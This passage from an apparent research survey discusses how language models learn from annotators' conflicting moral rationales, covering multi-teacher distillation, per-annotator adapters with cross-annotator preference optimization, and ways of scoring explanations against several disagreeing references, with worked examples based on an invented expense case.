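The answers are independent because the model learned from isolated examples. A researcher could instead put several cases judged by the same annotator into one training text, one after another. The target is then a mixture of whole sequences:

$$p(y_1,\ldots,y_k \mid x_1,\ldots,x_k) = \sum_a s_a \prod_{j=1}^{k} p_a(y_j \mid x_j),$$

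where $y_j$ is the reason and verdict for case $x_j$. The model can lower its loss on the second answer by using the first as a clue to who is writing. If type A and type B always answer differently, one answer identifies the type, and all the later answers should follow it.

Real people are less predictable, so suppose each person gives their type's usual answer 90% of the time. The table shows what a model that fits these sequences perfectly would do after a run of answers typical of type A.

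| Earlier answers typical of type A | Weight on type A | Probability that the next answer is typical of type A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

After two answers, the model is nearly as consistent as a person. Training on isolated examples doesn't teach a model to learn from its earlier answers, so such a model could stay at 0.50.

The method needs many judgments from each annotator and a record of who wrote each judgment. The 132 people in *Who Gets the Kidney?* each made 40 decisions, which would be enough for long sequences, but many moral datasets have only a few judgments from each person or don't identify the writer. Training on sequences also makes a model consistent only within one conversation. The weight on type A returns to 0.50 in each new conversation, so two users could get opposite advice about the same friend.

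Chen, Hong and colleagues train a separate version of the model on each annotator's text, which prevents the mixing altogether. But each version learns from far fewer examples.

### Remedies tested on mathematics and commonsense questions

In the most similar experiments, researchers train a small model on the reasoning that several larger models write when answering mathematics, science and commonsense questions. The larger models use different methods and sometimes make mistakes, so the researchers have to combine conflicting explanations. These conflicts are much easier to resolve than those between moral annotators because the questions have correct answers.

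**Joining steps from different teachers.** Kim, Cho and Han (2026), in *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation*, build one chain of reasoning out of steps from two teachers. They warn that taking the best step at each point produces "Frankenstein chains", in which the steps don't follow from each other. Their score for moving from step $u$ to step $v$ therefore has two parts:

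$$0.7 \times \text{quality}(v) + 0.3 \times \log(\epsilon + \text{coherence}(u,v)),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and both quality and coherence run from 0 to 1. A step with a quality of 0.9 and a coherence of 0.2 scores about 0.15. One with a quality of 0.7 and a coherence of 0.8 scores about 0.42, so the weaker step that fits better wins. An algorithm then finds the chain with the highest total.

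Stitching produced right answers to 528 (19.6%) of the 2,694 problems that the teachers' chains had got wrong. A student model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 36.8% to 42.2% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and from 93.4% to 94.5% on an easier set of problems. The student's gains come from the whole method, which also has the teachers correct each other's work and adds another stage of training, so they don't show how much the coherence score contributed.

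The coherence score would be a weak safeguard for moral rationales because it compares numerical representations of two steps to measure how similar they are in meaning. A's claim that honesty requires disclosure and C's claim that honesty required speaking to the friend first would probably score well together because they are about the same subject, even though they support opposite verdicts.

In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026) had three teacher models write a reasoning chain together. At each point, every teacher proposes the next step based on the chain so far, and the method keeps the steps that make the correct answer most predictable. The researchers compared this with choosing the best complete chain and with having another model merge the complete chains. The table gives the results for their largest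 student model.

| Training text | Correct answers in the training text | Student on AIME 2024 | Student on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 71.6% | 53.8% |
| Best complete chain | 84.8% | 75.0% | 62.1% |
| Chains merged afterwards | 91.2% | 12.7% | 9.0% |
| Chain written together | 93.1% | 79.6% | 70.2% |

Training on the merged chains ruined the student's performance, even though 91% of the chains reached the right answer. Yun and colleagues attribute this to length rather than to incoherence from mixing reasons. Merging compressed long explorations into short summaries, and the student stopped working through problems. The damage was much smaller on open-ended biomedical questions, for which they made a separate training set (86.0% before training and 83.0% after). For moral data, this means that a researcher who has a model combine ten rationales into one balanced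 paragraph can't judge the result by whether the paragraph reaches an acceptable verdict.

**Weighting the teachers.** Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, keep four teachers' texts separate but weight them differently on each question. A teacher's text gets more weight if it resembles the other teachers' reasoning, if its steps make the correct answer more likely, and if the student doesn't assign it too low a probability. The table compares this with training one student per teacher and averaging the students' parameters.

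| Training of the 7-billion-parameter student | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Commonsense (StrategyQA) | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 68.7% | 30.3% |
| Averaged parameters | 81.6% | 66.8% | 37.9% |
| Weighted teachers | 82.7% | 72.9% | 46.4% |

Weighting helped most on questions unlike those in the training data. With a smaller student, removing the score for agreement among teachers lowered performance by 4.6% on mathematics and 5.5% on the other tasks, and doubled the variability of the mathematics results. With the smallest student, Cui and colleagues' method reached 56.2% on MATH-500 and another method reached 58.1%, although they claim to beat every rival method on mathematics.

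The method assumes that a teacher who reasons differently from the rest is probably wrong. That is sensible in mathematics, but in the expense case it could give less weight to Group D, whose two members may mean exactly what they wrote. The method also needs a correct answer. If a researcher used the majority verdict, "acceptable", as that answer, the method would give less weight to rationales from Groups C and D because they make that verdict less likely.

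Another part of the training would do more harm. Cui and colleagues penalize the student when its answer depends on which teacher's reasoning it has just read. This makes sense for equations, because all sound methods of solving one should give the same result. With moral rationales, the penalty would teach the model to reach the same verdict whether it had just written A's reason or C's, so its verdict would no longer depend on the reason.

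*Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make reasoning consistent across questions. The researchers use a single teacher model, which tends to solve similar problems in different ways, and they think this makes its methods harder to learn. They have it solve a small sample of problems, group the solutions, and store short outlines such as "compute the unit rate, then combine quantities". For each new problem, the teacher receives the best-matching outlines and writes a solution that follows one of them.

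Compared with letting the teacher write freely, this method raised a Llama student's average accuracy over five sets of questions from 69.7% to 73.8%, and a Qwen student's from 67.0% to 73.2%. But most of the benefit remained when the researchers removed the outlines or picked them at random.

| Outlines given to the teacher | AQUA, Llama | AQUA, Qwen | MATH, Llama | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
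| Free writing, different format | 60.39% | 62.99% | 41.68% | 48.09% |
| Same format, no outlines | 66.54% | 72.24% | 48.89% | 60.07% |
| Same format, random outlines | 65.75% | 73.90% | 48.89% | 60.05% |
| Same format, matching outlines | 67.52% | 74.76% | 48.76% | 59.72% |

On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, matching outlines added 1.0 to 2.5 points over the same format without outlines, but they added nothing on the harder MATH problems. With outlines, the teacher used 435 distinct lines of reasoning on AQUA instead of 4,495. This tenfold reduction in variety mattered far less than the format of the answers.

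The students learned well from very varied reasoning, which is mildly reassuring about pooling. But a student can use either of two ways to solve an equation without contradicting the other, while the travel-budget case forces a choice between Groups A and B. A bank of moral outlines could make a model consistent by having it always identify who is hurt before it judges, but then the researcher has chosen Group B's principle over Group A's.

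### Whether students learn coherent reasoning

All these remedies assume that the student learns from the coherence of its training text. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) cast doubt on this in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They trained small models on answers paired with rationales that a larger model had written. The rationales improved the students' answers more when placed after the answer than before it, so the students didn't need to reason before answering to benefit. The improvement persisted when the researchers shuffled the words of the rationales placed after the answer, and a few key words worked about as well as the full text.

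A student model that learns equally well from scrambled sentences is probably learning which words and ideas go with which answer. It can't be learning how one step follows from another. In Yang and colleagues' controls, random outlines did almost as well as matching ones, which suggests something similar. Better verdicts after training on rationales are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason from them.

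If a student mostly learns associations from pooled moral rationales, contradictions between annotators may do little harm to the accuracy of its verdicts. But it would learn that "honesty" and "bonuses" go with "acceptable" without learning that Group A ignores losses while Group B's verdicts depend on them, which is what made the rationales worth collecting. The shuffling result applies to rationales placed after the answer, so a model that has to write its reason before its answer may depend more on word order.

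None of these experiments directly tests what happens when one model learns from different people's conflicting moral rationales. Liu and colleagues come closest, because many workers wrote the rules in their data. But they kept only situations with a single moral foundation, and they didn't check whether the rules conflicted or whether a model's answers were consistent from case to case. The 2026 studies used teachers who were all trying to reach the same correct answer.

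Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who think like Group A and people who think like Group B and having each person judge and explain the same twenty cases. They could train one model on the answers as isolated examples and another on each person's answers in sequence, then ask both models new sets of linked questions. If the model trained on isolated examples answered five linked questions consistently about 1/16 of the time, it would be answering each one as a newly drawn annotator would.

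## Training a model to reason as a particular annotator

A pooled model answers each question like a newly drawn annotator because nothing in its training input identifies who is judging. The alternative is to keep each person's verdicts and reasons together and specify whose answer the model should give. For a case $x$ and an annotator $a$, the model then learns

$$p(r, v \mid x, a),$$

the probability that this annotator would write reason $r$ and verdict $v$. The rationales of Groups A and B no longer compete for probability, because each is the target for a different annotator.

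### Ways to specify the annotator

The table shows four ways to tell a model that it should answer as annotator 4, who belongs to Group B.

| Method | What the model receives | What a new annotator requires |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | "Annotator 4" | More training |
| Example answers | Annotator 4's verdicts and reasons on other cases | Some answers to put in the prompt |
| Value profile | "Judges an act by who gets hurt, and sees no reason to report a friend if nobody is." | Enough answers to write a profile, or an interview |
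| Separate weights | The case alone, in a version of the model trained on annotator 4's answers | A new training run |

*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) treated each annotator's labels as a separate task for one shared model, and *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) gave each annotator a learned list of numbers. With current language models, researchers can write an annotator's identifier into the input. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3 8B to predict how 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding an identifier such as "unique identifier 72" to the input made the predictions of individual ratings much more accurate.

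Adding annotators' age, gender, race and education helped less than adding an identifier. Most of that gain came from people whose combination of attributes was unique, so the model was probably using the attributes as another identifier. For people who weren't in the training data, neither the identifier nor the attributes made a noticeable difference.

**Examples and profiles.** Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one language model read some of a person's ratings and describe the values behind them. They finetuned another to predict the person's remaining ratings from that description. To compare ways of describing a person, they measured how much each one lowers the loss on new ratings:

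$$\text{usable information} = \text{loss without the description} - \text{loss with it}.$$

Suppose the loss is 0.90 without any information about the person, 0.70 with example ratings, and 0.75 with a profile that summarises those examples. The examples provide 0.20 of usable information and the profile provides 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the information in the examples. On the four largest datasets, the best profiles kept over 70%. Demographics added little, except in a survey of political opinions. Unlike an identifier, a profile also worked for people who weren't in the training data.

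One of the four datasets was ValuePrism, which has no human annotators, so Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as if it were a person. Their model gave a 92% probability that refusing a vaccine was moral when the profile favoured individual liberty, and a 94% probability that it was immoral when the profile favoured the collective good. A model can therefore follow a profile on a moral question, but this doesn't show that it can predict a real person's moral verdicts.

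Unlike a list of weighted values, a written profile can include Group B's condition, but the model that writes the profile has to find the condition first. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values may fit the same ratings, and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. For example, it couldn't distinguish Group A from Group B using only their verdicts on the original expense case.

**Separate weights.** Training a full copy of a model for each annotator is expensive, so researchers usually train a small add-on called an *adapter*. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

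$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights, an adapter made of two rank-2 matrices contains 4,000 numbers instead of a million. But the total still grows with every annotator who needs a separate adapter. In *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025) therefore trained one small network to generate each annotator's adapter from an identifier. Their method predicted individual labels about as well as earlier specialised models, with far fewer trainable parameters. However, it needed careful tuning, and with some settings the model seemed to learn only the majority label. The method also didn't produce explanations for the labels it predicted.

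### Whether annotators have recognisable habits

Training on one person's answers makes sense only if that person judges and explains consistently. Chen and colleagues tested for this consistency in two datasets, each with four annotators who explained their answers. The first, VariErr, is the language-inference dataset designed to separate errors from real disagreement. In the second, R2, from the 2025 shared task on disagreement, annotators scored whether two questions are paraphrases on a scale from −5 to 5.

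They converted each label and explanation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Four explanations of one item have similar embeddings because they are all about that item. To reduce this effect, the researchers also embedded the item and removed its direction from the explanation:

$$e' = e - (e \cdot q)\,q,$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the label and explanation, $q$ is the embedding of the item, and both have length one. They rescaled the result to length one and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. The table shows how often it was right on new items, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

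| Annotations averaged | VariErr | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 100.0% |

Averaging helps because the content of different items mostly cancels out, while a person's habits recur. If the same is true of moral annotators, one rationale about the friend's expenses reveals little about its writer, but fifty rationales might show that the writer keeps asking who gets hurt.

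The classifier saw the labels too, so some of its success probably comes from how often each annotator chose each answer. In R2, one annotator gave low scores to 59% of the pairs, and another gave high scores to 79%.

### Cross-annotator preference optimization

Chen and colleagues first finetuned a separate adapter on each annotator's labels and explanations, using about 250 to 300 examples per person. Ordinary finetuning raises the probability of everything the annotator wrote, including much that anyone would write about the same item. To focus on what distinguishes the annotator, the researchers added a second round of training called *cross-annotator preference optimization* (CAPO).

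For each item, CAPO compares the target annotator's answer $z^+$ with another annotator's answer $z^-$. It measures how far training has changed the probability of an answer since the finetuning stage:

$$\rho(z) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, a) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, a),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the finetuned model it started from. The loss is

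$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(z^+) - \rho(z^-)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1. This is the loss from direct preference optimization, a common way to train models on people's choices between answers. There the rejected answer is usually the worse one. In CAPO it is a valid answer that happens to be someone else's.

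At the start, both values of $\rho$ are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the target's answer and halves that of the other answer, the loss falls to 0.626. It falls by the same amount if the probability of the target's answer doesn't change and the other answer becomes a quarter as likely, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better imitation of the target. In all four combinations of model and dataset that Chen and colleagues checked, the models had become less likely to produce answers that resembled the wrong annotator's. In three, their answers had also become more recognisable as the right annotator's.

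In VariErr, the two answers in a pair must have the same label. (In R2, their scores may differ by one point, because exact matches are rarer.) The label comes first in each answer, so

$$\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, a) = \log \pi_\theta(\text{label} \mid x, a) + \log \pi_\theta(\text{explanation} \mid x, a, \text{label}).$$

The label term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one from the other. Training can therefore lower the loss only by changing how likely the model is to give each explanation. The model's labels can still change as a side effect, because the same parameters produce labels and explanations.

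Allowing pairs with different labels made Qwen3's VariErr answers more recognisable, but cut its label accuracy from 0.627 to 0.575. Llama's accuracy barely changed.

### A same-verdict pair from the expense case

For an annotator in Group A, one training pair would be:

| Role | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chosen | "Acceptable. Honesty requires disclosure, whoever gains or loses." |
| Rejected | "Acceptable. The money comes out of colleagues' bonuses. It would be wrong to report her if nobody were hurt." |

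For an annotator in Group B, the researcher would swap the two. CAPO trains the model on the difference between the two groups' reasons, unlike methods that train on a majority label or a soft label.

Each annotator in Group A could also be paired with the other two members of the group. If all three wrote the same sentence, the model would learn nothing from those pairs, because the loss would stay at 0.693 whatever the model did. If they made the same point in different words, the model would learn to imitate their wording. The same-verdict rule also excludes pairs that combine Groups A and C, so the model could learn only from the earlier finetuning that the two groups draw opposite conclusions from honesty.

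After this training, Group A's adapter should rarely mention bonuses when it explains its approval, but it may not have learned to approve when nobody is hurt. The pair contains no verdict on the travel-budget version, and because the model gives its verdict before its reason, it could give Group B's verdicts with Group A's reasons. A researcher could collect each person's verdicts on such variations, include some in the finetuning data, and hold out the rest to test whether the model's verdicts change when that person's do.

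### Results for prompting, finetuning and CAPO

Chen and colleagues used two small models, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The tables compare three measures:

- *Accuracy* is how often the model gave the same label or exact score as the target annotator.
- *Recognisability* is the average probability that a classifier assigned to the right annotator after seeing 20 generated answers together.
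- *Attribution* is how often another language model, shown one generated answer and the four human answers to the same item, matched it to the right person.

Guessing would give about 0.25 on the last two. Each cell gives Qwen3's result, then Llama's.

| VariErr | Accuracy | Recognisability | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier only, no training | 0.472, 0.315 | 0.239, 0.258 | 0.237, 0.265 |
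| 50 examples in the prompt | 0.535, 0.380 | 0.344, 0.295 | 0.265, 0.260 |
| Profile in the prompt | 0.492, 0.338 | 0.234, 0.358 | 0.240, 0.253 |
| Profile and examples | 0.545, 0.412 | 0.494, 0.260 | 0.282, 0.275 |
| Finetuning | 0.638, 0.512 | 0.845, 0.909 | 0.300, 0.282 |
| CAPO | 0.627, 0.512 | 0.867, 0.924 | 0.328, 0.297 |

| R2 | Accuracy | Recognisability | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier only, no training | 0.292, 0.207 | 0.248, 0.255 | 0.237, 0.230 |
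| 50 examples in the prompt | 0.407, 0.273 | 0.809, 0.871 | 0.463, 0.367 |
| Profile in the prompt | 0.278, 0.180 | 0.649, 0.359 | 0.360, 0.260 |
| Profile and examples | 0.415, 0.273 | 0.947, 0.858 | 0.510, 0.370 |
| Finetuning | 0.450, 0.450 | 0.929, 0.963 | 0.512, 0.512 |
| CAPO | 0.455, 0.460 | 0.964, 0.985 | 0.560, 0.530 |

Finetuning produced most of the improvement. CAPO then raised recognisability and attribution a little in every case. Qwen3's accuracy on VariErr fell from 0.638 to 0.627, a difference of about four answers in 400 that could easily be chance.

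A model can sound like an annotator without judging like one. The most common label makes up about 52% of VariErr's annotations, so always choosing it would probably have matched Llama's accuracy of 0.512. Yet the classifier identified which annotator Llama was imitating with over 90% confidence.

In one VariErr item, the premise is that a man is "a bad lot" and the hypothesis is that he is dishonest. The target annotator explained that bad people can be honest or dishonest. The finetuned model wrote that the man could be dishonest but could also be a good person, which misses the annotator's point. After CAPO, it wrote that he is a bad lot but could be honest or dishonest.

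Improvements like this seem modest overall. Two people judged whether 200 answers from each method made sense as coming from the target annotator. They accepted 91 and 92 of the CAPO answers, compared with 87 and 91 of the finetuning answers. One accepted 90 of the prompting answers, while the other accepted only 54.

The profiles did much worse here than in the experiments by Sorensen and colleagues, who finetuned a model to use them and had it predict only ratings. Chen and colleagues' profiles were also fairly generic. Llama's profile of one VariErr annotator describes that person's explanations as concise, although they were the longest of the four annotators'.

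Larger models need less annotator-specific training. Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, given a profile and examples but no training, reached an accuracy of 0.655 on VariErr, higher than any of the small models. Its recognisability was 0.971 on R2 but only 0.542 on VariErr. Separate training may therefore be worthwhile mainly when an annotator's habits are subtle.

### One shared model or separate adapters

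Chen and colleagues also finetuned one shared adapter on all four annotators' answers, with an identifier in the input.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy, shared | Accuracy, separate | Recognisability, shared | Recognisability, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr, Qwen3 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.312 | 0.845 |
| VariErr, Llama | 0.575 | 0.512 | 0.256 | 0.909 |
| R2, Qwen3 | 0.443 | 0.450 | 0.800 | 0.929 |
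| R2, Llama | 0.385 | 0.450 | 0.305 | 0.963 |

The shared adapter separated the annotators much less well, and on VariErr it hardly separated them. Homayounirad and colleagues had cautioned that an identifier alone may not capture how a person judges. Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared adapter learned an average of the four annotators and made little use of the identifier. This would raise the training loss only slightly, because most of the words in an explanation depend on the item and not on the writer.

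The shared adapter learned from four times as much data, which may be why Llama was more accurate on VariErr with it. Orlikowski and colleagues' shared model used identifiers well, but it predicted a single rating and had at least 12,000 ratings for each task. VariErr had only 1,055 training examples, so a shared model might separate annotators better with more data. For now, separate adapters seem safer for preserving individual reasons, and a shared model may be good enough for verdicts.

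### Style, new annotators and privacy

Neither of Chen and colleagues' tasks involved moral judgments, and each had only four annotators. A person's moral judgments might be more consistent than their judgments about paraphrases, because people care about their principles, or less consistent, because their sympathies change from case to case. Few moral datasets have enough judgments with explanations from each person to test this.

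The models may also be learning how people write more than how they reason. A classifier given only 20 surface features, such as length, punctuation and the use of "might", identified the author of a single VariErr explanation 50.2% of the time, not far below the 57% for embeddings. One annotator often wrote just "irrelevant", while another liked "maybe" and "could be". The hedging might reflect a willingness to leave several interpretations open, or it might just be a turn of phrase.

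Chen and colleagues removed the part of the embeddings that a linear model could predict from these features. The classifier still identified the human annotators 98% of the time from groups of VariErr explanations, so the features don't account for everything. However, CAPO's advantage over finetuning shrank in some cases, particularly on R2. For moral data, a researcher could have a model rewrite every rationale in the same plain style before training. That would remove most of the differences in wording, though it might also remove a condition such as Group B's.

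Separate adapters are hard to use for new annotators because, in these experiments, they needed hundreds of explained answers from each person. A developer could start with example answers or a profile, or assign the newcomer to a group of similar people. Sorensen and colleagues grouped raters and gave each group a shared profile. With eight groups, they could predict ratings from the shared profiles about as well as from individual profiles on two of their four large datasets, but much less well on the other two.

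A model of someone's moral reasoning is also sensitive personal data. It might reveal their religion or politics, or produce opinions they never expressed. Chen and colleagues recommend anonymity and consent, and warn against using such models to infer private traits. Their results suggest that removing names may not be enough, since a collection of explanations can identify which of four people wrote it. One advantage of a written profile over an adapter's weights is that the person it describes can read and correct it.

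### Which annotator answers when nobody has chosen one

Most users won't specify an annotator, so the developer has to decide whose reasoning they see. For example, if a user asks about the travel-budget version of the expense case, the developer has to make this decision even with an accurate model of each of the ten annotators.

The developer could have the model reason as the same annotator for every user. If that annotator came from Group A, the model would tell everyone that reporting the friend is acceptable. Its answers would be consistent from case to case, unlike those of a pooled model, but seven of the ten annotators would reject this answer. The developer would also have to justify choosing Group A.

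Presenting several annotators' reasoning side by side would show the user, for example, that three annotators approve because honesty requires disclosure, while three others would approve only if somebody were hurt. The user could then see that it matters whether somebody was hurt, and check. Giving the number of annotators behind each answer would help avoid false balance. The disadvantages are longer answers, more computation and no single recommendation.

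The third option is to sample an annotator at random. Across many users, the answers would match the annotators' split, so 30% of users would get "acceptable" and 70% "unacceptable". The model would have to keep the same annotator for the whole conversation to avoid the inconsistency of a pooled model. Even then, users wouldn't know that other people were getting the opposite answer. Sampling is more useful for simulating a survey than for giving advice.

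When a system needs a single decision, the developer can combine the predicted judgments of several annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes Jury Learning, a 2022 method that predicts individual annotators' votes and lets the developer choose who is on the jury. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), the method needs information such as each annotator's race, education and politics. For moral cases, it might make more sense to choose jurors by the reasons they give, so that the jury includes both Groups A and B even though they usually vote the same way.

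When a model gives advice, it seems best to present several annotators' reasoning if their reasons conflict, and one is enough if they don't. But models of annotators can be wrong about how much people would disagree. When Sorensen and colleagues simulated 100 raters from their profiles, the predicted agreement explained less than a fifth of the variation in how often real raters agreed, partly because each item had only about five real ratings. A system can report that six out of ten people approved if ten people have actually judged the case, but for a new case it should make clear that the split is a prediction.

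## Scoring a model's explanation against conflicting references

Researchers usually judge a model's explanation by comparing it with a *reference rationale*, a reason that an annotator or expert has written for the same case. This works badly when the people who write the references disagree.

### Why one reference isn't enough

Suppose a model explains the expense case exactly as Group B did: "The money comes out of colleagues' bonuses. It would be wrong to report her if nobody were hurt." If the researcher kept only Group A's rationale as the reference ("Honesty requires disclosure, whoever gains or loses"), any measure based on shared words gives the model zero, because the two texts have no words in common.

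Group C's rationale, "Honesty required speaking to the friend first", scores higher because it shares "honesty" and a form of "require" with Group A's. Its Jaccard overlap with Group A's words is 2/12, or 0.17, even though Group C reaches the opposite verdict.

Comparing meanings instead of words wouldn't solve the problem, because groups A and B give different reasons, and a good measure of meaning should also show little overlap between them. The model has imitated three of the ten annotators perfectly, but its score depends on which annotator's rationale the researcher happened to keep.

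### Using several references

A researcher who has all ten rationales can use them in several ways:

- *Best match* compares the explanation with each annotator's rationale and keeps the highest overlap.
- *Average match* takes the mean of those overlaps over all the annotators.
- *Coverage* is the share of annotators whose reason appears somewhere in the explanation.
- *Match to the distribution* compares how often the model gives each reason with how often the annotators do.

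A fifth option is an *expert rubric*, which replaces the references with a list of weighted criteria. We can test all five on three invented explanations:

- *A's reason alone*: "Acceptable. Honesty requires disclosure, whoever gains or loses."
- *The list*: the reasons of all four groups, each introduced by "some people think", with no verdict.
- *The blend*: "Acceptable. Honesty requires disclosure, whoever gains or loses. The money comes out of colleagues' bonuses, and it would be wrong to report her if nobody were hurt."

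The table covers everything except the rubric. Overlap is measured by counting reasons instead of words, so the blend, which gives two reasons, has an overlap of 0.5 with Group A's single reason.

| Measure | A's reason alone | List | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's rationale as the only reference | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Group B's rationale as the only reference | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Best match | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
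| Average match | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Coverage | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average difference from the annotators' shares (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Best match favours an explanation that fully agrees with at least one annotator, which seems right for a single piece of advice. But a model that gave Group A's reason every time would always get full marks, so the measure doesn't show that the other groups' reasons have disappeared. Coverage and the match to the distribution both rank the list first and the blend above A's reason alone. The average match gives the blend and A's reason the same score.

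None of these measures penalises a blended explanation for contradicting itself, because they check each reason separately and finding a contradiction requires comparing reasons.

### Comparing shares of reasons

Machidon and colleagues give formulas for matching a distribution, which they used to compare the principles that annotators and models had ticked. For a group $G$ (the annotators, say, or a set of models) and a part $p$ of the test, the share of category $r$ is

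$$P_G(r \mid p) = \frac{\text{count}_G(r,p)}{\sum_{r' \in R_p} \text{count}_G(r',p)},$$

where $R_p$ is the set of available categories. The *mean absolute deviation* from the human annotators, $H$, is

$$\text{Deviation}(G,p) = \frac{1}{|R_p|}\sum_{r \in R_p} \left|P_G(r \mid p) - P_H(r \mid p)\right|.$$

Suppose a model explains the expense case ten times. It gives Group A's reason five times, B's three times, D's twice and C's never.

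| Reason | Annotators' share | Model's share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: honesty requires disclosure | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B: colleagues lose money | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| C: honesty required speaking to the friend | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| D: loyalty comes first | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The differences add up to 0.4, so the deviation is 0.4/4, or 0.10. If the researcher had used the tags "honesty", "harm" and "loyalty", the deviation would be zero, because the model cites honesty half of the time, as the annotators do. Those tags would not show that the model never gives Group C's reason.

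The size of the deviation also depends on the number of categories. The differences can add up to at most 2, so the highest possible deviation is 0.5 with four categories and 0.2 with ten. Even a deviation of 0.05 on a ten-principle checklist is a quarter of the maximum.

Machidon and colleagues warn that the deviation is "not a moral error score". It describes a whole set of explanations, so a model's explanations could cite harm and loyalty in the wrong cases and still have the right totals. It also doesn't detect contradictions. A model that generated the blend three times, Group C's reason twice and Group D's reason twice would have a deviation of zero, although three of its seven explanations contradict themselves.

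### How closely people match each other

A score means little until we know what a person would get. Suppose an eleventh annotator comes from the same population as the first ten. The probability that this person gives the same reason as a randomly chosen annotator is

$$0.3^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.26.$$

A typical person would score 0.26 on average match. A model that gives Group A's reason scores 0.30, which looks poor on a scale from 0 to 1 but is above the human average. The model scores higher only because it chose one of the most common reasons, so a score above the human level doesn't show that its reasons are better than people's.

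*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) measured, on part of its data, how much people agreed on reasons. The dataset contains 3,000 tweets in Portuguese, Italian, Persian and English. Annotators chose up to three moral categories, such as harm or betrayal, for each tweet and highlighted the words that justified each choice (the rationales).

Two people annotated each Portuguese tweet. The Jaccard overlap between their highlighted words was 0.590 for the first rationale, 0.632 for the second and 0.551 for the third, an average of 0.591. (The paper's text gives an overall average of 0.631, which doesn't match these figures.) These scores are well below 1, which would mean identical highlights, even though highlighting words in a tweet is a simple task and the annotators had already discussed their disagreements and improved their scores.

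On the same tweets, Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason step by step, scored 0.301 on ordinary overlap and 0.565 on best match. The first score is about half the human level, and the second is almost equal to it. But the human scores don't seem to have been calculated with best match, which would probably raise them too, so comparing them with 0.565 favors the model. To compare a model with people fairly, researchers need to score both the same way.

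Taking the best match in this dataset also mainly means choosing between moral categories. Each tweet can have a separate rationale for each category, such as harm or betrayal, and the measure uses whichever one the model matched most closely. It therefore doesn't test whether the model agrees with at least one of several people who disagree. In the other three languages, only one person annotated each tweet, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

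The checklists of Machidon and colleagues allow a direct comparison between models and annotators. On commonsense cases, the models overlapped with the annotators 83% as much as the annotators overlapped with each other.

### MoReBench's criteria and scores

*MoReBench* scores each answer against criteria written by 53 experts rather than against references, with an average of 23 criteria per scenario. The researchers told the experts to test one point per criterion, avoid relying on a moral theory, and include only points that most good answers would share. In about 59% of the scenarios a person asks for advice, and in the rest an AI system has to act.

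In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to continue when a climber, Alex, shows signs of altitude sickness. The rubric gives +3 for weighing at least two competing values, +3 for reaching a clear conclusion, and −3 for recommending that the team leave Alex behind. It also gives +2 for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, although the scenario describes Alex only as the most reliable.

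To score a piece of reasoning, let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$. Let $c_j$ be 1 if the reasoning meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,c_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}.$$

The scoring used here follows the paper's description of the score and the rule that Zhu and Lazar state in words. The formula printed in *MoReBench*, taken literally, would also give credit for meeting negative criteria. Under the rule used here, an empty answer gets some credit for avoiding negative criteria, and in the Himalayan case it would score 6/51, or 0.12.

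The next table applies the rule to the three explanations of the expense case, using an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | A's reason alone | List | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers honesty | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Considers harm to colleagues | +2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Considers speaking to the friend first | +2 | No | Yes | No |
| Considers loyalty | +2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reaches a clear conclusion | +3 | Yes | No | Yes |
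| Contradicts itself | −3 | No | No | Yes |
| Score | | 9/15 = 0.60 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 8/15 = 0.53 |

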